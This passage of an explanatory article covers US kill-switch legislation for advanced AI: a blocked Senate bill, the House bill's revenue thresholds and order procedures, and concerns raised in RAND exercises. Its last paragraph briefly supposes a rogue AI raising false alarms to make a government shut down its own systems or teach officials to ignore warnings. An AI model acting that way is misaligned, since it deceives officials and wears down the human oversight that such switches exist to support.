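Others object to the powers themselves. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced AI models but leave the companies in charge of using it. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul warned that such a broad requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

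Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill, which covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. But the bill gives the government more power over those companies. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime, and the request fails if the department doesn't answer within five days. It can also go to court. The bill sets no date on which an order expires, so a mistaken one could last for some time.

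Participants in two of RAND's exercises worried that government-required shutdown switches in many connected products could threaten security and civil rights. Such a switch could also stop a hospital's scheduling system, and an intruder might find a way to use it. A hostile state or a rogue AI could also set off false alarms to make a government shut down its own systems or to teach officials to ignore the next warning.
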